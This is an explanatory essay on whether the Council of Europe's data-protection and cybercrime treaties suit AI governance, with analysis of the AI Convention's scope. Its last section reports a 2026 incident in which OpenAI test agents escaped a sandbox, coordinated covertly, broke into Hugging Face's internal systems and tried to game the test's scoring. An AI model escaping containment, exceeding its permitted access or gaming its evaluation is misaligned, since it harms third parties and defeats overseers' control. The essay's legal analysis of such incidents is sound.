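# Where data-protection and cybercrime treaties fail as models for governing AI

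## The two treaties and the case for copying them

Convention 108, a treaty from 1981, protects people whose personal data governments and companies process by computer. The Budapest Convention, from 2001, commits states to punish hacking and related crimes and to help one another investigate them. The Council of Europe produced both treaties, and countries on several continents have joined each. People who want an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite them as proof that a European organisation can write rules for a new technology and see much of the world adopt them. The Council tried to repeat this in September 2024, when it opened an AI treaty for signature. How far the older treaties support hopes for an AI treaty depends on why they succeeded, and the problems they dealt with were fairly specific.

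The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, though every EU country belongs to it. All its members have signed up to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights oversees how they apply it. The Council cannot legislate, but it drafts treaties that each government can decide whether to join.

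### Signing, ratifying and acceding

A state that signs a treaty declares its support and usually means to join, but it becomes a party, bound by the treaty's duties, only when it ratifies. Ratification normally takes a vote in parliament and a formal document that the government deposits with the Council, and it can come years after signing. South Africa signed the Budapest Convention in 2001 and Ireland in 2002, and neither has ratified. South Africa held back over concerns about its sovereignty, according to *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025), which compares the Council's cybercrime treaty with a newer one from the United Nations. Ninety-six countries had signed the UN treaty by early December 2026, but only three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The treaty takes effect only after forty ratifications.

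States outside the Council generally join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but begins with an invitation. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* lists the steps for the Budapest Convention. The candidate drafts or passes a law to implement the treaty, and its government writes to the Council's Secretary General. If the existing parties agree, the Council invites the state, which then completes its domestic procedures and deposits its accession. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo call the vetting stringent. Reviewers examine the candidate's criminal law, investigative procedures and human rights safeguards. Every party must consent, and the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, must approve by a two-thirds majority.

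The Seychelles has just gone through this process, with a little over eighteen months between invitation and binding obligation. The Council of Europe invited it to join on 18 June 2025, with five years to accept, after its officials had taken part in Council training programmes (CADE, *Seychelles invited to join Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). The National Assembly unanimously approved accession in July 2026 (Seychelles Nation, *Assembly approves accession to Budapest Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026), and the government acceded on 17 September (Council of Europe Treaty Office, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The convention enters into force for the country on 1 January 2027 (Dutch government Treaty Database, *Convention on Cybercrime*).

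Governments normally have a draft law before they are invited to join, so the list of parties partly reflects reforms they had already begun. The prospect of joining may well have prompted some of those reforms, but a country's joining is not by itself evidence that the treaty changed anything.

### Convention 108: rules for files on people

Convention 108, whose formal name is *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing of Personal Data*, dates from 28 January 1981, when the Council of Europe invited states to sign it amid concern about computerised files. The *Explanatory Report* on the convention accepts that automatic processing has great advantages for whoever keeps the files, but says those advantages should not weaken the position of the people on file. The convention entered into force on 1 October 1985, after the required five member states had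 ratified it.

Article 2 of the data-protection treaty defines two central terms broadly. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual, and automatic processing covers storing data, performing logical or arithmetical operations on them, and altering, erasing, retrieving or disseminating them. Article 3 applies the rules to both the public and private sectors, so a tax office and a mail-order firm must follow the same principles.

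Article 5 sets out those principles. Whoever processes personal data must obtain them fairly and lawfully, store them for specified and legitimate purposes, and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The data must be relevant, not excessive, accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Nobody may keep them in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The Council of Europe's *Convention 108 and 108+* summarises the rights gained by the people concerned as access to their data, correction of false information and objection to certain kinds of processing.

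These obligations bind states and apply to companies only through national law. Each party must write the principles into its own law by the date the convention takes effect for it. Article 10 also requires each party to provide sanctions and remedies, but does not prescribe the size or type of penalty. Article 11 allows parties to give people more protection than the convention requires. Independent national data-protection authorities supervise compliance, and the convention gives them a legal basis for working with their counterparts abroad.

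The convention also governs data that cross borders. A party may not forbid transfers of personal data to another party, or subject them to special permission, solely to protect privacy. The Council of Europe explains in its commentary on the modernised version that all parties have accepted a common core of rules, so each can expect a certain level of protection from the others. Harmonisation means making different states' laws alike enough that they can work together. Here it gives a government easier access to data from abroad in return for protecting data at home.

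A hotel group in Mauritius might send its guests' records to a booking office in Mexico. Both countries are parties to the convention. The names and passport numbers are personal data because they relate to identifiable guests. Under laws that follow the convention, the group may hold them to manage bookings but may not pass them to an insurer looking for customers, because that purpose is incompatible with the first. The group must correct a wrong date of birth if a guest points it out, and it cannot keep passport numbers indefinitely without a reason. Mauritius cannot block the transfer to Mexico on privacy grounds alone. If the Mexican office mishandles the records, Mexican law must offer a remedy.

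The Council of Europe counts 55 parties to Convention 108 on four continents, and its treaty log for November 2026 shows no new ones. Russia is a party, while the United States, Canada and Japan are only observers, according to the Council's *national information*. Updating the treaty has gone slowly. In 2018 the Council adopted a protocol modernising it as Convention 108+. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and had 34 after Moldova ratified in May 2026, according to *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

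### The Budapest Convention: offences, powers and help across borders

The Council of Europe's members negotiated the cybercrime treaty together with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in Budapest in November 2001. It has three interdependent parts: a list of offences, a set of investigative powers, and rules for co-operation.

Articles 2 to 10 of the treaty, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), require every party to make it a crime to access a computer system without right, intercept non-public transmissions, damage or suppress data, or seriously hinder the functioning of a system. Parties must also criminalise trading in programs or passwords meant for such acts, computer-related forgery and fraud, offences involving child sexual abuse material, and copyright infringement on a commercial scale. Nearly every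 article requires the act to be intentional and without right, and a security tester who holds a hacking program for authorised work commits no offence.

The list gives states some discretion. A party may limit the offence of illegal access to cases where the intruder defeats a security measure or has a dishonest intent, and the offence of damaging data to cases of serious harm. Two parties' laws can therefore differ in wording and scope but still be similar enough for a prosecutor in one country to recognise the crime described by a prosecutor in the other.

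Computer records can vanish quickly, so parties must give their authorities power to order the preservation of stored data for renewable periods of up to ninety days. The authorities must also be able to search computers, to order people and service providers to hand over data, to collect traffic data in real time (a message's origin, destination, time and size), and, for serious offences, to intercept the content. Most of these powers apply to any crime with electronic evidence, so they cover phone records in a murder case. Article 15 subjects the powers to human rights safeguards, including proportionality and, where appropriate, supervision by a judge or another independent body.

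Suppose that in 2027 someone breaks into a bank's computers in the Seychelles, and the trail leads to a rented server in Japan. Both countries are parties to the cybercrime treaty. The hosting company may soon delete its logs, so the cybercrime unit of the Seychelles police, which the government has named as its 24-hour contact point, asks Japan to have them preserved. Japanese authorities order the company to keep the logs and not to disclose the order.

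That allows time for the slower step, a request for mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another state's criminal case. The General Prosecutor's Office in the Seychelles sends the request to the central authority in Japan. Japan may help only if the act is a crime under its own law too, a condition called dual criminality. The treaty makes this condition easier to meet because the two countries' statutes can name or categorize the conduct differently, and both countries have had to outlaw break-ins of this kind. Japanese investigators then obtain the logs with powers that the treaty required Japan to create.

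Japan could still refuse, for example because it considers the offence political or judges that helping would prejudice its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Before refusing, it must consider whether it can grant part of the request, and it must give reasons if it refuses. The procedure provides no way to force an unwilling government to hand over the logs.

The convention had 75 parties in June 2024. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties, two signatories and thirteen other states invited to accede as of 2 June 2026. The Council of Europe records that the Seychelles then acceded in September and Kazakhstan on 14 October, bringing the total to 84, though the treaty does not bind either state until 2027.

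An additional protocol from 2022 has fared less well. By June 2026, four states had become parties and another 48 had signed without ratifying. The protocol lets investigators approach foreign service providers directly for some kinds of data. The Council of Europe's *The convention on cybercrime* explains that it is needed because only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision.

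### The argument for doing it again

Wade Hoxtell makes the case for using the earlier treaties as models for governing AI in *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2025), a policy brief from the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. He argues that states facing a new problem often turn to an organisation that has dealt competently with similar ones. The Council of Europe has decades of experience with digital rights and data, and its earlier conventions show that its treaties can achieve global reach.

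The two treaties have a good record on reach, with some qualifications. The brief names Convention 108+ as the data-protection precedent, but this modernised treaty is not yet in force, and the 55 parties belong to the 1981 version. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo point out that China, India and Russia have stayed outside the Budapest Convention and are unlikely to join. Some governments in the Global South dismiss it as a European convention that they had no part in writing. That discontent helped Russia win a UN General Assembly vote in 2019, by 79 to 60, to start work on a rival treaty. Supporters of the Budapest Convention can fairly reply that more than ten countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, joined it during the UN talks. A treaty can evidently be worth joining without three of the world's largest states, but whether that would be true of an AI treaty depends on its purpose.

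The supporters' best argument is probably the treaties' wording, which describes what people do with data and computers without specifying the machines. As a result, both treaties still apply, although Convention 108 dates from 1981, before websites existed, and the Budapest Convention from 2001, years before smartphones became common. The Council of Europe holds that the core principles of Convention 108 "have stood the test of time". A committee of the parties to the Budapest Convention issues guidance notes that apply its old articles to newer practices, such as ransomware or networks of hijacked computers, without amending the treaty. GPPi's brief predicts that the AI treaty will age well for the same reason, since it sets out principles that later interpretation can adapt.

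This argument has some merit, but technology-neutral wording lasted in the older treaties because the acts it described stayed the same. Breaking into a computer without permission is recognisably the same act in 2026 as it was in 2001. Even so, the Council of Europe decided that Convention 108 needed modernising to cope with new technologies. An AI treaty would need to cover similarly stable acts, or else rely on principles so general that parties could comply while doing very different things.

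Supporters can also point to the Budapest Convention's influence on states that never joined. The Council of Europe reports that by December 2025, 164 states, or 85 per cent of the world's total, had used the convention as a guideline or source for their own legislation. That is nearly twice the number of parties, so the treaty has served as a model law as well as a binding agreement. Using a text as a source is a loose measure, however. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, only 54 per cent of states had specific investigative powers for electronic evidence broadly in place by the end of 2025. Such powers are harder to copy than offences because they require trained police and courts able to supervise them.

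Governments also copy cybercrime law out of self-interest. A law against hacking is useful to a country even if its neighbours have none, and more useful if they have one too. Kenya therefore did not have to give up something it wanted to join. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya to share cybercrime information with 76 nations* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved accession in February 2026 and that Prime Cabinet Secretary Musalia Mudavadi justified it to parliament by citing the danger of attacks that strike several states at once.

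Finally, the Council of Europe has institutions that support the treaties. Committees of the parties follow how states apply them, and an office in Romania trains police, prosecutors and judges. The committee for Convention 108 has already spent part of its June 2026 meeting drafting guidelines on privacy in systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to the Council's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026). A new organisation would need years to acquire this experience, but it is experience of personal data and criminal justice. Inspecting the training of a powerful AI model would call for skills that neither treaty has required.

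### Conditions behind the success

The way the two conventions operate suggests that they depend on five conditions, though neither text states them. An AI treaty modelled on the conventions would depend on the same five.

Both treaties regulated conduct that could be defined. A legislature can define "access without right", and a court can decide whether it happened. Data protection is vaguer, but a judge can still ask what purpose a firm gave for collecting a record and whether it used the record for something else.

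The joining states also had compatible interests, which helped. Almost every government wants to catch people who rob its banks, and many want data to flow in for trade. The Budapest Convention lets a government refuse a request that touches something it wants to protect. The system survives because most requests concern ordinary criminals whom the other state has no interest in protecting. Rivals competing for the same technology would be in a different position.

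Both treaties also deal with large numbers of ordinary actors, such as hotels, banks, clinics, hosting companies and thieves. Because no single actor matters much, regulators and prosecutors can take cases as they come, build up precedents and make an example of an offender. Few of these actors are important enough for a government to shield.

Others can also check much of the compliance with these treaties. States publish their criminal codes, so anyone can compare them with the cybercrime treaty. A hotel guest can demand to see the file the hotel keeps on them. If Japan does not send logs that the Seychelles has requested, the Seychelles knows and is entitled to the reasons. These checks do not require inspectors in foreign laboratories or a way to catch a government that is determined to cheat.

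The last condition is that a treaty must be useful even when many states stay outside it. Most of the world's states are outside Convention 108, and more than half are outside the Budapest Convention. A gang in one of those countries can go on stealing, and its victims' losses may be heavy, but each additional party still reduces the remaining harm, so partial coverage is worth having. A treaty meant to keep anyone from building an AI system capable of catastrophe might fail because of a single developer in one country outside it.

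## The Council of Europe's AI Convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention) is a direct attempt to repeat what the Council achieved with data protection and cybercrime. When the Council's Committee of Ministers made AI a priority in July 2019, it cited the global reach of the older conventions. More than seven years later, the AI Convention is still not in force. It would place real duties on a government that uses AI to decide who gets a welfare benefit, but it requires much less of the companies that build the most capable models. This is mostly because of how governments negotiated it.

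### Five years from study group to treaty

Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) reconstructs the negotiations from documents and seven interviews conducted in July and August 2025. It is longer and more critical than his policy brief recommending the older treaties as models. He interviewed a government participant, two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a European Commission official, an AI expert, and one representative each of civil society and industry. Their recollections are weak evidence of motives, because there are only seven of them and most had a stake in the talks. The dates and the final text are better established.

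In September 2019 the Council set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Its study of December 2020 recommended a new binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or an update of existing treaties. A consultation in 2021 found broad support for a binding treaty, but respondents already disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. All 46 member states could vote, and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part as observers.

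According to Hoxtell, the United States and the European Commission, the EU's executive, dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote. The Commission was still trying to get the EU's own AI law, the AI Act, passed. Its officials deliberately slowed the treaty talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023 and ended in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

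Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance*, Javadi attributes their exclusion to the United States. Hoxtell's interviewees recall that Britain and some EU governments also pressed for confidentiality, partly because negotiating positions had been leaking.

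Companies seemed largely unconcerned about the treaty. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part, but industry attendance fell considerably after the committee released a working draft in July 2023. By then it was clear the treaty would consist of general principles for governments to interpret. American firms expected no new regulation from it, and firms in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

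### Breadth before depth

The negotiators had to choose between precise, demanding rules and a text that many states could accept. The European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred the second. The AI Act would impose detailed rules on EU countries whatever the treaty contained, and complying with the Act would also satisfy the treaty. A mild treaty therefore had no drawback for them at home, while a strict one might have attracted few countries outside Europe.

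The Americans also wanted general language. Congress had not settled on an approach to AI, and the Biden administration could promise only what existing US law allowed. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position. Campaign groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch wanted outright bans on some uses of AI and independent oversight. They won a requirement for governments to have risks to human rights assessed, but the treaty as a whole kept to the general language the Americans wanted.

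The convention, reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), leaves its parties considerable discretion. Article 12 requires each party to take, "as appropriate", measures to promote the reliability of AI systems. Article 16 obliges parties to assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium, but does not require them to ban anything. Many other articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty states that existing laws can be enough, that administrative guidance can count as a measure, and that the treaty creates no new human rights. A government that considers its present law adequate can therefore ratify without passing new laws.

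Articles 14 and 26 impose firmer duties. Where an AI system could significantly affect someone's human rights, Article 14 calls for enough documentation to let that person contest a decision, and for a way to complain to a competent authority. Article 26 requires an independent national body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. These provisions resemble Convention 108's right of access to one's own file and its independent supervisors, and they suit the same kind of problem, in which an organisation makes a decision about an identifiable person.

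### The dispute over companies

One of the most contentious questions was whether the treaty should bind private companies. The EU wanted it to cover companies unless a state chose to exempt them, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a state chose to include them. American negotiators insisted from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms working for those bodies. President Biden's executive order on AI likewise applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain again sided with the United States. Javadi thinks the United States might have left the negotiations if it had lost.

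The United States largely won. Hoxtell calls the result an opt-in for companies and Javadi calls it an opt-out, but they are describing the same clause. The Commission did secure automatic coverage of contractors working for public authorities, and a requirement that every party declare how it will deal with the rest of the private sector. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the AI policy advocacy group CAIDP, quotes the regret of the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly that the text does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

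The EU has not yet got what it hoped for from the concession, which weakened the treaty largely to accommodate the United States. The United States signed on the first day but is not currently bound by the treaty, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump, who has rescinded Biden's order. Canada, Japan and Britain have also signed, so the compromise may still bring in some of the states that asked for it.

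### The dispute over national security

On national security, the two sides reversed roles. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it. They reasoned that any government might one day apply to join, and that a state that disregards human rights, such as China, should not be able to become a party while exempting its security services. The Commission could not agree because EU governments had given it no mandate to include national security in the treaty. They regard national security as their own affair and had just insisted on excluding it in the negotiations over the AI Act. The United States eventually gave way.

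On each of these questions, the treaty reflects the position of whichever side wanted it to cover less. The Americans narrowed its coverage of companies, and the Europeans its coverage of security, so it covers less than either would have accepted alone. This happened among allies with similar legal traditions, with no declared rival taking part. The Budapest Convention's negotiators could agree on more because they all wanted to catch the same criminals, whereas each of the leading negotiators of the AI convention had its own interests to protect.

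### What Article 3 covers

Under Article 3(1), each party "shall apply" the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's main obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do.

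The Council of Europe explains that to "address" a risk, a party must have measures in place and not merely acknowledge the risk. But it adds that a party need not pass legislation and can rely on voluntary measures. A code of conduct that companies write and sign themselves could count.

The official Dutch Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, reproduces the three declarations made so far. The EU undertakes to "apply the principles and obligations" to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU, and will do so through the AI Act. Norway makes the same commitment without naming a law. Ukraine declares that it "shall take other appropriate measures" but does not specify any.

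Suppose that Norway and Ukraine have both ratified the convention, and that a family is refused a flat because an AI system gives the parents a low score. If the landlord is a city council, both countries have much the same duty to give the family enough information to challenge the decision and somewhere to complain. If the landlord is a private company, Norway has promised that the same obligations will apply, but Ukraine could point to a voluntary code for letting agents and still comply with the convention.

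The consequences are larger for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models among the most capable of their time. Their main products are general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, so their uses are not fixed in advance. Article 3 applies differently to such a model at each stage of its lifecycle.

Paragraph 3 generally leaves the company's training and testing of the model outside the treaty. It exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would probably cover trying out a persuasive chatbot on unsuspecting voters, but probably not measuring in a closed laboratory whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Parties should still exchange information about risks that arise in research, though only "as appropriate".

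Campaigners had asked for binding duties at this stage. According to Hoxtell, governments replied that such duties would stifle innovation and that the risks arise when people use a system. The second argument is reasonable for software that ranks job applicants, which cannot harm anyone until an employer uses it. It is much less convincing for a model that can break into computers, because a thief could steal the model before release, or it could escape its test environment.

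According to the explanatory report, once a company releases a model, the model's design and development should in principle comply with the treaty. But neither Article 3 nor the commentary on it defines "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the exemption would last indefinitely if a developer kept its most capable model for its own staff and never sold it.

The company's duties when it sells the model to the public depend on the declaration of the country concerned. If a welfare ministry buys access to the model to assess claims, the treaty applies in full to that use, including the company's work under the contract, but this does not by itself extend the treaty to the rest of the company's business.

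An intelligence agency might use the same model to search intercepted messages or find weaknesses in a foreign network. Paragraph 2 frees parties from applying the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, regardless of whether the government or a contractor carries them out. According to the commentary, the treaty still generally covers ordinary police work, as well as civilian uses of a system that also has security uses, and exempt activities must still comply with existing human rights law. But a government will probably be the first judge of its own security interests. Meyer, in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, calls the phrase "particularly elastic" and notes that governments have invoked national security to justify tariffs on steel.

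Paragraph 4 excludes national defence from the convention. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit, so better drafting could not have brought it in. A treaty on military AI would have to come from a different institution, however well the Council has handled cybercrime and data protection.

### A list of crimes and a list of principles

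The AI Convention is weaker on companies than both of the treaties it was supposed to emulate. Articles 2 to 10 of the Budapest Convention require every party to make it a crime to break into a computer, intercept private transmissions or sabotage a system, whether the offender is a student or the director of a company. Parties can vary only minor details of an offence, and none can declare that it will deal with private hackers through "other appropriate measures". Convention 108 also applies its principles to both the public and the private sector.

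The difference matters for co-operation, which under the Budapest Convention depends on the parties having matching offences. One party to the AI Convention might have a detailed statute and another a voluntary code. Neither could tell from the other's membership what companies there may do, and the treaty gives them no procedure for obtaining evidence about those companies. It provides for exchanges of information, periodic reports to the other parties and the "friendly settlement" of disputes.

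The security exemption has partial precedents in the Budapest Convention. That treaty punishes access "without right", and an intelligence officer who breaks into a foreign network under a national statute probably has that right in the eyes of his own government. A party can also refuse assistance that would harm its security. The Budapest Convention could work despite these gaps because much of the harm it was meant to reduce came from private criminals. In frontier AI, the most important actors are a few companies and the governments that use their models, so similar gaps leave much more of the problem uncovered.

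Hoxtell is more optimistic and expects technology-neutral wording to preserve the AI Convention as it has preserved the Budapest Convention. But the Budapest Convention, unlike the AI Convention, names acts with some precision. The AI Convention may well last, since few developments in AI could make a duty to "address" risks obsolete, but that duty could stay in force for decades without constraining anyone very much.

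He argues more convincingly that national judges, and indirectly the European Court of Human Rights, can use the convention's principles as benchmarks when they apply existing rights. A judge might rely on the convention, for instance, to hold that an AI system may not override a human decision-maker. Over time, such rulings could clarify the convention's vague articles, at least among the Council's members. They would have little effect in the United States, Canada or Japan, which are not under the European Court's authority.

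Like its predecessors, the treaty can also do some good with few members. If an AI system rejects a Norwegian's benefit claim, a right to contest the decision helps the claimant whether or not Brazil has joined. This advantage applies to the treaty's main subject, the rights of people affected by AI, but not to the danger that one developer somewhere builds something catastrophic, which the treaty barely addresses.

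### One party so far

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The signatories are the EU and twenty states, five of them from outside the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026).

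The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect roughly three months after the fifth. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so unless one does, the three must come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

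Several web pages report that the treaty is already in force. One is *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI. An update dated August 2025 says the treaty will take effect on 1 November 2025, after ratifications by countries including Britain, France, Norway and Moldova. The Dutch record shows no ratification by any of the four, and France has not signed in its own name.

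The only ratification, by the EU, has probably changed little. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the EU should implement the convention only through the AI Act and other existing EU law, and that the Act already covers most of the convention's obligations in more detail. Ratification makes those rules more awkward for the EU to repeal later, though any party can leave the convention on about three months' notice.

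Other signatories have more to do. Switzerland signed in March 2025 and is drafting a law on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Public consultation on it is not due until spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the Swiss communications office, OFCOM. But slowness alone is weak evidence of failure. Convention 108 took more than four and a half years to collect five ratifications and take effect, and the AI Convention has been open for signature for just over two years.

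### Joining a treaty that others wrote

Meyer, writing in December 2024, doubted that the AI Convention would spread far beyond the states that negotiated it. States generally want a say in drafting treaties that they will have to obey. He pointed to the states that stayed out of the Budapest Convention, including Egypt and Indonesia, and to the rival UN treaty, and feared the same for an AI treaty drafted largely by European and North American governments. The existing texts on AI already have this problem. A UN report he cited found that only seven states had adopted all the main international documents on AI governance, while 118 had adopted none.

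Being left out of drafting a treaty does not always stop states from joining it. Brazil and Nigeria joined the Budapest Convention without having helped to draft it. Exclusion seems to deter large powers, which expect to write rules themselves, more than it deters smaller states with something to gain.

Supporters of the AI Convention can add that its loose wording makes joining easier. A state with little AI law can adopt the principles without copying the EU's laws, and it can choose how to handle its companies. Hoxtell reports that Chile, Ecuador, Brazil, Ghana, South Korea and Cameroon have shown interest in becoming observers. He also expects some governments to ratify early to gain influence over the Conference of the Parties, where members will discuss how the treaty works.

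None of those six countries can join yet. Under Article 31, states that took no part in the negotiations can accede only after the treaty is in force, and only by invitation, which requires the consent of every existing party. These terms are narrower than Hoxtell's description of the treaty as open to any state. Slow ratification in Europe is therefore delaying expansion elsewhere.

The benefits of joining the AI Convention are also less obvious. Members of the Budapest Convention can ask more than eighty governments for evidence in criminal cases. The AI Convention offers no comparable service. The Council has developed a method called HUDERIA for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, and about a hundred people from thirty countries attended a training session on it in June 2025. But states can use HUDERIA without signing the treaty. Parties from outside the Council must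 also help pay for the Conference. A government might still value the reputation that comes with membership, or a voice in later decisions, but these are weaker incentives than access to evidence in criminal cases.

For a future UN treaty on AI, Javadi would prefer to reverse the order, starting with binding rules and fewer parties, then campaigning to bring in the rest. He compares this to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the nuclear-armed states have not joined. A strict AI treaty could easily end up the same way, with firm rules for countries that have no frontier developers. Starting with broad membership at least keeps states such as the United States, Britain and Japan within reach.

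The central question is whether a broad treaty can later be made more demanding. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and the Conference of the Parties can propose amendments. But an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so states that join because the obligations are light can veto stricter ones. A separate protocol would avoid this veto because it would bind only the states that ratify it, but states have been slow to ratify the protocols that update the older treaties.

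The Conference can also recommend how to interpret the text, much as the parties to the Budapest Convention issue guidance notes. It could, for example, advise that a voluntary code is not enough to "address" the risks of general-purpose models. A recommendation would be quicker than a protocol and perhaps more useful, but it would not oblige a reluctant government to act.

A party can amend its declaration at any time without asking the others. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters expect parties that spare their companies now to develop their approach as their domestic regulation evolves. Ukraine could move to Norway's position, or Norway to Ukraine's, by sending a letter to the Secretary General.

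## Computer-crime law and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The Budapest Convention's list of crimes is much firmer than the AI Convention's principles, but every offence requires someone to have acted deliberately. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. A person who did the same would face an ordinary hacking charge in any country that belongs to the Budapest Convention, but lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime in this case.

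### From 9 to 21 July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, which relied on the first statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face, OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the filters that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then used other flaws and stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's internal systems.

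The agents reached the open internet on 9 July and breached Hugging Face two days later, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the American law firm Ballard Spahr. The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. It had reported the intrusion to the police, but did not know whose agents were responsible.

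OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI employees began to notice signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18–19 July. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. OpenAI later added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, though it had found nothing else as serious.

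METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then investigated the agents' behaviour and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The report describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. Many had tasks that an oversight in the test's design had made impossible to solve properly.

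The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage of the report quoted on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. However, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed the number of attacking agents and called the incident a "warning shot".

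### Access without right

Illegal access under Article 2 of the Budapest Convention must be intentional and without right. The agents certainly gained access. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which guides courts but does not bind them, defines access as entering the whole or any part of a system, by any method. Sending a file or an email to the system does not count, but the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's internal machines and collected credentials there. Some parties to the convention punish access only if the intruder gets past a security measure, and the agents did that too.

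Whether the agents acted "without right" is slightly less obvious, because Hugging Face invites the public onto its site. According to the drafters, anyone who maintains a public website consents to visits, including by automated programs that retrieve information. The agents would not have intruded by downloading public datasets, but this consent does not cover internal data and passwords.

OpenAI could not rely on the exception for authorised security testing either. The owner of a system, or someone else with rights over it, has to authorise the test, so OpenAI could authorise its agents to attack its own machines but not Hugging Face's.

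### Whose intention?

The convention's requirement that offences be committed "intentionally" is difficult to apply to AI agents. The agents' reasoning contained something that looks like knowledge of wrongdoing, but an AI agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. The convention's penalties are also written for human offenders, since Article 13 requires the sanctions for individuals to include the possibility of prison.

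The staff who ran the test intended the agents to hack only the targets OpenAI had set up for it. According to OpenAI, nobody told the agents to enter another company's network or foresaw that they would. Intending the agents to hack test targets does not amount to intending the intrusion, even if the staff should have supervised them more closely.

The convention does not specify how much foresight is enough to count as intent. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters agreed to leave the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national interpretation. In several continental legal systems, people who foresee a result as possible and accept it can count as having intended it. Other systems require a person to aim at the result or be practically certain of it.

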